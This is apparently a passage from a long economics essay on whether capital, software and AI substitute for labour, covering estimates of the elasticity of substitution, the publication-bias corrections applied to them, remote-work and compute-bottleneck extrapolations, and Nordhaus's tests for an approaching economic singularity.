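| Chirinko and Mallick | US industries, long-run changes in capital and its cost | 0.40 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) | Trends in labour shares and investment prices across countries | about 1.25 |
| Oberfield and Raval (2014) | US factories, added up to all manufacturing | 0.7 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Nine industries in 12 countries, 1998–2007 and 2011–2019 | 0.54 |

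A firm can't replace its factory the month after wages rise, so year-to-year data make substitution look harder than it is. Chirinko and Mallick therefore filter out fluctuations that last less than eight years. Including these fluctuations lowers the estimate by 40% to 70%. They also remove any change in technology that affects all industries equally, which is an advantage over using a single national series. A change that affects only some industries could still distort the result, but they find similar values when they try to correct for it.

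Karabarbounis and Neiman found that labour's share fell more in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. The direction of this effect is a direct test of whether σ is above one. If the cost of capital falls by 20% relative to wages, a labour share of 66.7% falls to 65.4% when σ is 1.25, but rises to 69.6% when σ is 0.4.

Comparing countries removes worldwide trends in technology, but countries where machines became cheap quickly may also have automated quickly for other reasons, and the method would count that as substitution. Gechert and colleagues cite later work by Andrew Glover and Jacob Short that attributes the high estimate to biases of this general kind. In their own analysis, estimates from country data are about 0.2 higher than estimates from industry data, other things equal, which is too small to explain all of the gap between 1.25 and 0.4.

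Oberfield and Raval's approach shows why a factory's elasticity isn't the economy's. When wages rise, each factory buys more machines, but products from factories that use a lot of labour also become more expensive, so customers switch to products from more automated ones. Suppose factories have an elasticity of 0.5, half of spending goes to factories with a capital share of 20% and half to factories with a share of 47%, and the elasticity of demand between their products is 3. Then the elasticity for the whole group is

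0.92 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 3 = 0.70.

The weight of 0.08 measures how much capital shares differ across the factories, and would be zero if they were all the same. *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2018) gives general formulas for economies where producers also buy from each other.

The threshold of one applies to income before depreciation, which is also what matters for output growth in the models. The threshold is higher for income after depreciation. Chirinko and Mallick calculate that in 2013 more capital would have raised capital's net share of corporate income only if σ exceeded 1.68.

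### Correcting for publication bias

Gechert and colleagues gathered 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 published studies. About three-quarters are between zero and one, and 21% are above one. The mean is 0.9 when each study is given equal weight, which seems to support the common assumption that σ is one.

Selective publication inflates that mean. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so researchers who get one tend to change their method or leave the result out. An estimate equally far above the true value looks plausible and gets published. Suppose the true σ is 0.5 and each study's estimate has a standard error of 0.5. If journals published only positive estimates significantly different from zero, the published estimates would average about 1.25.

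Imprecise estimates in this literature are much higher on average than precise ones, whereas without such selection they would only be more scattered. Estimates also cluster just above the usual cut-off for statistical significance, with 30 in a narrow band above it and only 9 in an equally narrow band below. Gechert and colleagues fit a line relating each estimate to its standard error and read off the value for a perfectly precise study, which is 0.5. Four other methods give values between 0.43 and 0.55.

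They then predict the σ that a well-designed study would find. The prediction falls to 0.3 for a study that uses differences between industries instead of countries and takes the equation for capital into account. A longer list of preferred methods also gives 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.60.

Assumptions about technology make surprisingly little difference to the estimates in these studies. Allowing for steady technical change lowers the average estimate by about 0.1, compared with 0.4 in Nordhaus's data. His national series may be unusually sensitive to this assumption because it has only one observation a year and both capital per worker and technology trend upwards.

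The figure of 0.3 could still be too low. It relies heavily on the constructed cost of capital, where errors bias estimates of σ towards zero. Many of the 121 studies also share data, so they provide less evidence than 121 independent studies would, and averaging can't remove an error common to all of them. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates have been rising, but only by about 0.004 a year.

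For capital as a whole, the evidence clearly favours a σ below one, probably between 0.3 and 0.7. Estimates from industries and factories mostly agree, even though they use different data and have different weaknesses. The main contrary evidence comes from comparisons of countries and from national data analysed without a trend. In both, substitution is especially easy to confuse with technical change.

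### Computers and software

Most of these estimates cover a mixture of buildings, vehicles, machinery and computers, whereas Nordhaus's model uses the elasticity between information capital and everything else. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that the economy-wide figure tells us little about AI because it combines so many kinds of capital. The elasticity also depends on the workers. Earlier research discussed in the review found that new equipment complemented educated workers but often replaced less-educated ones.

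Nordhaus calculated separate elasticities for information capital from its share of the value of all US private fixed assets. An elasticity above one means that an asset's share rose as its relative price fell.

| Asset | 1965–1989 | 1989–2000 | 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Communication equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |

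At an elasticity of 0.60, each halving of the relative price of computers went with a 52% rise in their relative quantity, so their value fell by 24% compared with other assets. If official statistics understate how fast computers improved, the true fall in price and the true rise in quantity were both larger. Correcting for this would bring the elasticity closer to one but not above it, because computers' share of the total value still fell.

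A more basic weakness is that these figures compare computers with other capital, not with workers. A firm that replaces filing cabinets with a server raises the measured elasticity without replacing any workers. The method also treats every change in an asset's share as a response to its price, so it counts a new use for software as substitution. When the price barely moves, the method produces absurd results, such as an elasticity of 387 for research and development in 1989–2000.

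Aum and Shin, in *Is Software Eating the World?* (a different paper from the 2026 draft with the same title), use data on Korean firms and workplaces to measure substitution with labour directly. They estimate an elasticity of 0.6 between equipment and labour but 1.6 between software and labour. They argue that this difference helps explain why studies of individual firms usually find values below one while a falling labour share seems to require a value above one. In their model, better software accounts for two-thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share between 1990 and 2018. About half of that effect comes from replacing workers and the rest from higher profit margins.

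If σ were 1.6 for all information capital in Nordhaus's model, and such capital started with 4% of income, its share would reach 80% after about 18 doublings of effective information capital, instead of 33 at σ = 1.25. But software has to run on equipment, which the same study finds is a complement to labour, so this doesn't show that software could take over the whole economy.

By contrast, the 2026 draft by Bontadini and colleagues finds an elasticity of 0.39 between software and all other inputs, and 0.82 for software, computers and communication equipment together. In a version with several kinds of capital, a 1% fall in the price of this combined digital capital raises its quantity relative to labour by only about 0.6%.

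The two studies measure slightly different things. Bontadini and colleagues use industry averages and exclude the information and communication industry, which includes software producers, while Aum and Shin observe individual workplaces. Aum and Shin's figure is closer to what the models need, but it comes from one country. It is therefore uncertain whether σ is above one for software, whereas the evidence for computers and other equipment mostly puts it below one.

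Bontadini and colleagues give reasons why their estimates may be too low. Firms increasingly rent computing through the cloud, and national accounts usually record this as a running cost instead of capital, so the firms appear to use less capital than they do. Firms also need time to reorganise before new software can replace much work. Without data on tasks, nobody can separate substitution within tasks from substitution between them, so the estimate could be low even if machines completely replace workers in the tasks they can do.

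### Measuring AI capital

All these data predate the widespread use of generative AI, so models that include AI as a separate kind of capital assume an elasticity. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* tries values from 1.5 to 10. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, run their model of a Latin American economy twice, first with AI as a substitute for workers in formal jobs and then as a complement. Cheaper AI reduces demand for those workers in the first case and increases it in the second.

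Bontadini and colleagues propose replacing such assumptions with an estimate, by tracking AI capital's share of income and its rental price. If AI capital's income rises relative to wages as its rental price falls, σ is probably above one.

They made a first attempt to estimate the price using 19 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. The price of processing a fixed amount of text fell by an estimated 24.5% a year, or 38.5% after adjusting for the models' growing abilities. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is about 14% to 56%.

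The adjustment is rough because it divides the price by a score on a scale with an arbitrary zero, like Celsius, so a model that scores 150 isn't 15% more capable than one that scores 130. The draft also misdates some releases, placing GPT-5 in January 2026 when OpenAI released it in August 2025.

AI spending and output are growing fast enough to allow a simple calculation of an elasticity. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites estimates by Anton Korinek and a co-author that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000%. If spending rose 2.4-fold a year and output 21-fold, and the spending is treated as the cost of the output, the price of that output fell by 89% a year. Dividing the logarithmic growth in quantity by the logarithmic fall in price gives an elasticity of about 1.4.

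This isn't a reliable estimate of σ, because much of the spending was investment in future capacity and many customers were using AI for the first time. AI also became able to do new tasks during those years, which would raise its share of income even if tasks were poor substitutes for each other. As with the falling labour share, the figures could reflect easy substitution or a change in technology.

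## Can an elasticity measured in ordinary times be applied to an economy full of machines?

An elasticity of substitution describes a single point on a production function. Write output per worker as y = f(k), where k is capital per worker. The elasticity at that point is

σ(k) = f′(k) × [f(k) − k f′(k)] / [−k f(k) f″(k)].

Under competition, f′ is the return on capital, f − kf′ is the wage, and f″ measures how fast the return falls as capital accumulates. All three depend on k, so σ can too. An estimate of σ describes how the function bends near the mixes of capital and labour that economists have observed. The CES formula assumes that σ is the same at every other mix.

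The observed mixes of capital and labour cover a narrow range. Capital intensity, measured as capital services per hour worked, rose 3.1-fold between 1948 and 1987, according to older official figures, and 2.4-fold between 1987 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Business Sector* series. The total rise since 1948 is about 7.4-fold, or slightly less than three doublings. In the earlier example with σ = 1.25, capital's share of income reaches 80% only after a 33,000-fold rise, or 15 doublings.

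Even this comparison overstates the historical change, because the 33,000-fold figure refers to effective capital per effective worker, and workers have become more productive too. If labour-augmenting technology improved by 1.8% a year, as Growiec and Muck (2019) estimate in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, the ratio of effective capital to effective labour has less than doubled since 1948. Data from poorer countries widen the range, but mostly by adding economies with less capital. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), points out that estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and calls it "truly heroic" to extend them over several orders of magnitude.

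### A thousandfold increase in remote work

Matthew Barnett made an extrapolation of this kind in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. He asked how much the US economy would grow if AI could do all remote work, meaning work that a person can do from home with a computer. He had GPT-4o classify the tasks in a US database of occupations, and it labelled 34% of them as remote. He then treated output as a CES function of remote work R and non-remote work N:

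Y = [0.34 R^ρ + 0.66 N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity between two kinds of work, but the difficulty is the same as with capital and labour, since machines supply the extra remote work. Barnett considered increases in remote work of 100-fold to 1,000-fold, which would mean tens of billions of digital workers. If R rises 1,000-fold and N stays the same, the formula gives

- σ = 10: [0.34 × 1,000^0.9 + 0.66]^(1/0.9) = 303
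- σ = 0.5: [0.34/1,000 + 0.66]^(−1) = 1.51

So output rises about 300-fold in one case and 1.5-fold in the other. The lower figure becomes 1.9-fold if half of the displaced workers move into non-remote jobs, which is close to the doubling that Barnett reports for his pessimistic case, and 2.3-fold if they all do. A critic of the article puts the range at 1.5-fold to 3-fold.

Barnett considers the high elasticity more realistic. He fitted the formula to US data since 2008, including the pandemic, and got a σ of 12.9, though he warns readers to take this "with a huge grain of salt". He also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers, which suggests a value near 4 after correction for publication bias. His lower figure of 0.5 comes from studies of how consumers trade off food against other goods.

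The choice between σ = 4 and σ = 10 hardly matters, because output still rises 241-fold at the lower value. It matters much more whether σ would stay that high while remote work grew 1,000-fold.

### An elasticity that starts at ten and collapses

A published reply to Barnett shows that an elasticity measured in ordinary times might not apply to an economy full of machines. The reply divides the economy into two kinds of firm, accountants and bricklayers, which both use some remote and some non-remote work. Consumers choose how much to buy from each. The most striking version uses these parameters:

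| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Accounting's share of consumer spending at the start | 34% |
| Remote work's share of accounting costs | 75% |
| Remote work's share of bricklaying costs | 25% |
| Elasticity between remote and non-remote work inside each firm | 0.01 |
| Elasticity between accounting and bricklaying for consumers | 44 |

Neither kind of firm can replace non-remote work with remote work, but consumers can switch to accounting when remote work gets cheaper. As with Oberfield and Raval's factories, the elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average:

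0.23 × 44 + 0.77 × 0.01 = 10.1.

The weight of 0.23 depends on how much the two kinds of firm differ in their use of remote work, and on how large each kind is. It shrinks as consumers switch from bricklaying to accounting. Once little bricklaying is left to switch away from, the weight approaches zero and σ falls to 0.01. Each unit of accounting still needs a quarter of a unit of non-remote work. Non-remote work made up 58% of all inputs at the start, so output can't rise much above 0.58/0.25, or 2.3 times its starting level.

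The next table compares this economy with a CES economy that has the same σ and the same share of remote work at the start.

| Increase in remote work | Output with σ constant at 10.1 | Output with two kinds of firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4-fold | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10-fold | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 383 | 2.3 |

The two economies are almost identical until remote work has quadrupled, so no one could tell them apart using national data from that range, however accurate.

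The reply gives the starting share of remote work as 34%, to match Barnett, but these parameters give 42%. This error doesn't affect the argument. If remote work makes up only 13% of bricklaying costs, the share is 34%, and a consumer elasticity of 26 keeps σ at about 10. The ceiling then rises only to about 2.6.

The assumed consumer elasticity of 44 is a bigger weakness. Nordhaus's estimates for broad categories of spending were around one, and few people would stop paying for bricklaying because accounting had become cheap. The example proves that σ can collapse, but not that it would. The collapse can also be much milder. In another version, where accounting is 99% remote, bricklaying is 1% remote and the consumer elasticity is 10, σ starts at 9.6 and output rises more than 50-fold before non-remote work stops the increase.

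The reply also mentions a widely used calibration by Baqaee and Farhi, with elasticities of 0.9 for consumers substituting between industries, 0.5 between intermediate inputs and factors such as labour, and 0.001 between different intermediate inputs. Any average of these numbers is below one, so if they are roughly right, the problem with Barnett's optimistic case is its initial σ of 10, and a bottleneck would arise even without a later collapse in σ.

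### What the pandemic measured

Barnett's high estimate relies heavily on evidence from 2020. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Many people stopped working altogether, which could explain much of that fall. Barnett argues that GDP would have fallen much further if remote and in-person work were poor substitutes.

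According to the reply, the tasks that moved online were the easiest to move. The fact that accountants can work from home doesn't show whether more accounting can make up for fewer bricklayers. Government stimulus also supported output, and the fitted σ doesn't account for that. Both problems probably raise the estimate.

Barnett himself raises a similar doubt, that output may have held up because a large share of tasks could always have been done remotely, and not because remote tasks are good substitutes for the rest. He answers that his conclusion would still hold, since a larger remote share means that AI could take over more of the economy. That supports his claim that the effect would be large, but not the 300-fold figure. If 60% of work were remote and σ were 0.5, unlimited remote work would raise output 2.5-fold, or about 6-fold if all the displaced workers found equally productive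 non-remote jobs.

Barnett also acknowledges that official statistics may have missed a fall in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video. After the reply's author pointed out an error in his graphs, he corrected them, and his article now assumes that half of displaced workers move to other jobs. Neither change addresses the argument that σ could fall.

The reply also disputes 0.5 as a lower limit, because some studies of how industries use each other's products find elasticities close to zero. If σ were 0.2 and nobody changed jobs, a 1,000-fold increase in remote work would raise output by only 11%.

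### An elasticity that starts low and rises

Assuming a constant σ can also understate future growth. Suppose that in 99% of the economy, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, and capital earns a third of the income. In the other 1%, machines work without people, so output there rises in proportion to capital. Suppose also, for simplicity, that owners split new capital between the two parts in fixed proportions and that the workforce doesn't change.

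| Increase in capital | σ at that point | Output | Output if σ had stayed at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100-fold | 41 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000-fold | about 870 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

An economist who measured σ at the start would correctly get 0.51 but would miss the small automated sector that eventually produces almost everything. Growth theorists have used functions like this before. Growiec and Muck discuss one from a 1990 article by Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli, an ordinary Cobb-Douglas function plus a term proportional to capital.

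In this example, σ changes because the economy moves along a fixed production function. Technology can also change the function itself. In the model based on Hanson's work, σ can jump from one to infinity when robots become worth building. Each newly automated task also changes how well machines as a whole replace workers. An elasticity estimated from past data can't include the effect of machines that nobody had yet built.

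Davidson, crediting Charles Jones, gives a related reason to expect σ to rise. When one input suddenly becomes abundant, firms at first have no good way to use it. Over time they invent methods that suit the new mix, so substitution is easier in the long run than in the short run. Davidson adds that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise work in weeks instead of decades. That seems more plausible for software research than for construction, where new methods need new buildings and equipment.

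### Functions in which the elasticity varies

If σ isn't constant, economists could estimate how it varies. Growiec and Muck let σ change by a constant percentage for each 1% change in some other variable. They try six variables, including relative prices, effective capital per effective worker, and the ratio of capital to output.

They fit these functions to US data for 1948–2013 and reject a constant σ. Their estimates of σ stay at about 0.8 to 0.9 until the 1980s and then decline. In their preferred estimates, σ is higher when capital is more abundant, so accumulating more capital would make substitution easier. But when they allow machines to improve as well as workers, the change in σ is often statistically insignificant.

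The recent decline in σ may also depend on how they measure capital. By their measure, effective capital per effective worker has fallen since the 1980s. But if we use the Bureau of Labor Statistics index instead and keep the same 1.8% growth in labour productivity, the ratio rises by about 28% between 1987 and 2013.

These functions fit the past about equally well, and Growiec and Muck say that none is clearly better. The next table extends three of them to the 33,000-fold rise. In the formulas, k is effective capital per effective worker, relative to its average for 1948–2013.

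| What σ depends on | Fitted formula | σ after a 33,000-fold rise | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of capital's income to labour's | 1 − 0.134 k^(−8.0) | just under 1 | 32% |
| Wage relative to the cost of capital | 0.796 + 0.608 ln k | 7 | 99.8% |
| Effective capital per effective worker | 0.793 k^0.644 | about 640 | over 99.9% |

In the top row, σ cannot exceed one at any level of capital. In the other two rows, it rises above one when k is only about 40% above its post-war average. Sixty-five years of quarterly data are not enough to distinguish an economy that ends up close to Cobb-Douglas from one where labour's share of income almost disappears. Letting σ vary avoids an assumption that the data reject, but it makes the extrapolation even more sensitive to the choice of formula.

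### Looking inside the total

Another remedy is to break the economy into parts whose elasticities are more likely to stay the same. The reply to Barnett recommends studying supply chains in detail to find where bottlenecks would appear. In its example, someone using national data would see σ collapse only after remote work had quadrupled, while someone studying a single accounting firm would find the elasticity of 0.01 immediately. But a realistic model needs hundreds of elasticities, which are hard to estimate, and each of them could also change.

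Task models hold the elasticity between tasks fixed and let the set of automated tasks grow. Jones and Tonetti do this for the whole economy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does it for AI research. In the latter, the elasticity between research tasks is below one, and each 1% improvement in AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%.

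The extrapolation then depends on μ. Suppose AI technology improves 1,000-fold, the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and the tasks combine as in the simple task model. The limit that human researchers set on total research effort rises 1,000-fold if μ is 0.5 and a million-fold if μ is 1. An assumption about μ is easier to discuss than one about σ, because people can ask when machines will be able to do particular tasks. But it still requires projecting a trend from early automation onto the hardest tasks.

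Jakub Growiec has also proposed dividing the inputs differently. His hardware–software framework, which Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use in a simplified form, separates physical action from the instructions that guide it:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).

Here K is hardware of all kinds, including robots and computer chips, and H is human mental work, which supplies instructions. AI is software that can also supply them. Hardware and instructions are always complements, because each needs the other, as a lorry and its driver do. Human and AI instructions are complements while AI is a tool, and become substitutes once AI can do every essential task alone.

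Under this division, growth could become rapid later even if σ is low when measured today. Suppose the elasticity between hardware and instructions is 0.5, and hardware earns a third of income. If AI makes instructions almost unlimited, output with the existing hardware triples. In the earlier example economy, where capital equals three years' output, each unit of capital would then produce one unit of output a year instead of a third. With 25% of output saved and 5% of capital wearing out each year, the economy would grow by 20% a year. That just reaches Nordhaus's threshold, even though hardware and instructions remain complements. Growth would stay at 20% unless the hardware also improved.

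The framework doesn't predict whether or when human and AI instructions will become substitutes. Growiec and colleagues treat the change as a scenario, with an intermediate stage in which some tasks still need people. They replace an uncertain elasticity with an assumption about what AI will be able to do.

### Computing power and researchers

The same problem arises in the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve itself with a fixed supply of chips. AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress with an equation of the form

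growth of Q ∝ Q^(φ−1) × F(C, L)^λ,

where Q is the quality of AI software, C is computing power for research, and L is the number of researchers, human and artificial. As before, λ is the exponent on research effort, while φ measures whether ideas get easier or harder to find. (They write A for software quality.) Once AI can replace human researchers, better software lets the same chips run more of them, so L rises in proportion to Q.

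If σ between computing power and researchers is above one, F eventually rises in proportion to Q as well, and progress accelerates if φ + λ exceeds one. If σ is below one, the fixed computing power limits F, and progress accelerates only if φ alone exceeds one. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above one implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers.

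Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at that scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu measure computing power by the number of such experiments it could run, they get −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

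Weak data make both figures doubtful. For lack of better information, Whitfill and Wu assume that research always uses a third as much computing power as training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which is a serious problem for an estimate of how companies vary that number.

Even a reliable estimate of σ might not apply for long. In an online discussion of the work, Whitfill agreed that σ might change over time, and that predicting an explosion means extrapolating over more orders of magnitude. If σ started above one and later fell below it, AI progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

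In research, as in the rest of the economy, small differences in σ matter little at first but much more once one input has grown far more than the other. Davidson's CES example gives computing power and researchers equal weight. With computing power fixed, 10 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast if σ is 1. With 100,000 times as many researchers, progress is 20 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 316 times as fast if σ is 1. Even unlimited researchers could speed up progress only about 6-fold if σ is 0.71, 32-fold if it is 0.83, and about 1,000-fold if it is 0.91.

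Davidson also argues that computing power isn't fixed, because when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. If better software multiplies both inputs equally, F doubles whenever Q does, and progress accelerates if φ + λ exceeds one, whatever σ is. The argument fails if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest models, because those models keep growing. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress in algorithms. The strength of the bottleneck therefore depends at least as much on how large useful experiments must be as on σ.

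### The case for a constant elasticity

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that links investment in computing to automation and economic growth, also uses a constant substitution parameter. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed it, considered this a significant limitation. He pointed to work by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs on how the relationship between people and AI changes as AI improves. AI that does routine tasks makes experienced professionals more valuable, but more capable AI might replace or supervise them. Golub suspected that many of the model's qualitative predictions could change if the parameter varied over time or across the economy.

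Still, he recommended publishing the paper and advised against changing the parameter in this version. He valued explicit formulas because they provide "a starting point to argue about". The dispute over remote work supports this view. Barnett's model had one equation and published code, so a critic could rerun it, find an error and show which assumption produced the 300-fold gain. A model with hundreds of industries would be more realistic, but few readers could check it.

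The alternatives to a constant σ also require extrapolation. Growiec and Muck's functions need a rule for how σ changes, task models need a future pace of automation, and the hardware–software framework needs a date when AI stops being a tool. Each of these assumptions could fail outside the range of the data, just as a constant σ could. The value of a constant σ is also the easiest assumption to vary. A modeller can run the same economy with σ at 0.5, 1 and 2, and readers can see how far the conclusion depends on it.

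However, this test only compares economies in which σ never changes. It would miss both the example of the accountants and bricklayers, where σ falls from 10 to almost nothing, and the economy with a small automated sector, where σ rises from 0.51 to about 870. A modeller could instead let σ change partway through the simulation and report how much capital the economy accumulates before the results diverge from those with a constant σ. In these two examples, a constant σ gives nearly the right output for a 4-fold and a 10-fold increase in capital respectively, which is about the increase the United States has seen since 1948.

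## Do economic data show a singularity approaching?

In Nordhaus's model, a singularity requires σ to be above one, and its approach should cause changes in economic data well before growth reaches 20% a year. Nordhaus looked for these changes in US statistics and concluded in 2017 that the singularity "is not near". Figures from late 2026 show employees receiving a smaller share of income and firms investing heavily in computing, but productivity growth is still ordinary. This is good evidence that the economy isn't already well into a gradual acceleration, but much weaker evidence about the effects of machines that nobody has built yet.

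### The six tests

| Test | Prediction | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | Above one | Income shares and inputs, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Productivity by decade, 1890–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | All income except employees' pay, 1948–2015 | Positive |
| Capital-output ratio | Rising ever faster | Private capital and business output, 1960–2012 | Negative |
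| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Value of private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains | Faster growth in industries that use computers | Productivity by industry, 1987–2014 | Negative |

Nordhaus called the first test ambiguous because his estimates of σ fall on both sides of one.

Nordhaus's second test used total factor productivity, or output per unit of capital and labour combined. Its growth rate rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus regards faster productivity growth as the model's central prediction but a poor way to identify the cause, since many things besides substitution can raise productivity.

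The ratio of private capital to business output fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.2% a year in the 1990s and 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012, whereas an approaching singularity should make it rise. Information-processing equipment grew relative to output, but the rate slowed from 6.4% a year in 1960–1990 to 3.9% a year in 2000–2012.

This test depends on how well statisticians measure quality. In the earlier example economy with σ = 1.25, the ratio of effective capital to output rises 2.4-fold in the first ten years. If statisticians ignored quality and counted the same machines at cost, capital would appear to fall by 11% relative to output, because each dollar of machinery now produces more. The official figures do adjust for quality, though perhaps not fully. The ratio also needn't rise ever faster, contrary to Nordhaus's claim, because output eventually becomes proportional to effective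 capital and the ratio levels off.

The productivity test partly covers this weakness. If statisticians measure the improvement in machines, it counts as more capital and raises the capital-output ratio. If they miss it, the extra output looks like higher productivity. Rapid improvement across a large part of the capital stock should therefore have shown up in at least one of the two series, but it showed up in neither.

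Nordhaus applies similar reasoning to the claim, made by Google's chief economist Hal Varian, that official statistics miss an explosion of productivity from Silicon Valley. Businesses bought 77% of the information technology sold in the United States in 2002. If airlines' computers, for example, were much better than the statistics suggest, airlines would appear to produce more from the same inputs, so their measured productivity would jump. From 1987 to 2014, productivity grew by 7.6% a year in computer and electronics manufacturing, but by no more than 2.7% in any other industry Nordhaus lists. Productivity growth did not speed up generally after 2000. The industries where it sped up most included data processing, but also oil and gas extraction.

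This test would miss gains that go directly to consumers. Nordhaus estimates that consumers' purchases of information technology equal about 2.5% of GDP. He calculates that if official figures understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate total productivity growth by 0.025 points. But 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25 points, a quarter of the measured growth rate for 2000–2014, so hidden gains could matter more than he suggests. Still, an error of the same size each year would hide some growth but not an acceleration.

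### How two positive results become a century

Nordhaus fits a straight line to capital's share of income and lets its slope change in 2000. For the whole economy, he reads the result as a rise of 0.47 percentage points a year since then. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches 80%. At that rate, the share would rise from about 40% in 2015 to 80% in 85 years, in 2100. Nordhaus gives this date a margin of 20 years either way, though his summary table lists the wait as 100 years.

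The choice of data matters more than that margin suggests. In a regression of this kind, the 0.47 normally measures the change in slope, so the later slope is 0.47 plus the earlier slope of −0.02. The next table makes this addition for each of his regressions with a change of slope, again starting from 40%.

| Series | Year the slope changes | Rise per year afterwards (percentage points) | Years to reach 80% |
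|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 2000 | 0.45 | 89 |
| Non-farm business | 2000 | 0.32 | 125 |
| Whole economy | 1990 | 0.16 | 250 |
| Non-farm business | 1990 | 0.06 | about 670 |

Nordhaus considers the non-farm business series better measured, yet his date comes from the series for the whole economy.

A straight-line projection also gives a later date than his model does. In the example economy, capital's share starts at a third and at first rises by 0.59 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 80% after 79 years, but in the model it takes 55. A similar correction would bring Nordhaus's date forward by a few decades.

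The data series is also broader than the model's capital share, which covers only information capital. The series counts everything that isn't employees' pay, including income from housing. Nordhaus cites research suggesting that housing and measurement problems explain much of the increase. Productivity also grew slowly while the share was rising. In the model the two should speed up together, so something other than rapidly improving machines probably raised the share.

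The other positive test also shows a slow trend. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property rose from 4.6% of private fixed assets in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012, and their share grew by about 1.5% a year. At that pace, they would take another 137 years to reach 80%. Most of the increase came before 1990, and at the slower pace since then, reaching 80% would take more than 400 years. The category also includes medical equipment, photocopiers and films. Computers and software alone made up 2.1% of private fixed assets in 2012.

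### How the tests changed

The 2015 Nordhaus draft reached the same conclusion without testing σ or looking for hidden gains industry by industry. It tested whether capital goods were getting cheaper at an increasing rate and whether wage growth was speeding up, and found neither. The price of capital relative to wages fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s but only 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012, and growth in real pay in private business slowed from 2.6% to 1.5%. The 2015 draft therefore had four negative results and two positive ones on the supply side, while the 2017 draft had three negative, two positive and one ambiguous.

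The 2015 draft also estimated that free internet services were worth $135 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. It assumed that 245 million adults each spent half an hour a day online for personal purposes, and that an hour online was worth $9 more than the alternative. Those assumptions give about $400 billion, which would add roughly 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth over 20 years, rather than the draft's 0.04. Nordhaus left the calculation out in 2017.

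Nordhaus published the article in 2021 under the same title. In its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he still finds that the singularity is not near, but he calls the conclusion tentative and says the tests "can give early warning signs". In the introductions to both drafts, he had promised only a "running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating or accelerating, which is easier to provide than a warning because it doesn't have to come before the event.

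Robin Hanson responded to the 2015 draft in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. He accepts that the data are evidence against the draft's model but notes that other models of a singularity are possible. He calls Nordhaus's work a good standard for future efforts and asks whether anyone can find a simple model that fits the data better.

Hanson says that the best estimates had the opposite sign to the prediction in four of the six tests. This slightly overstates the productivity result, because the draft found that growth after 1990 was 0.03 percentage points lower, with an equally large margin of error. He adds that the best estimates put σ below one. Nordhaus later reached a verdict of "ambiguous", giving more weight to his own national data and to the comparison of countries that found a σ of 1.25. The larger body of evidence now supports Hanson for capital as a whole, but the question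 is still open for software.

Jones and Tonetti's task model is one answer to Hanson's request. It fits decades of steady American growth with an elasticity of substitution between tasks well below one, yet it still allows growth to explode.

### The indicators in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, and close to the long-run rate of 2% that Trammell and Korinek give for rich countries.

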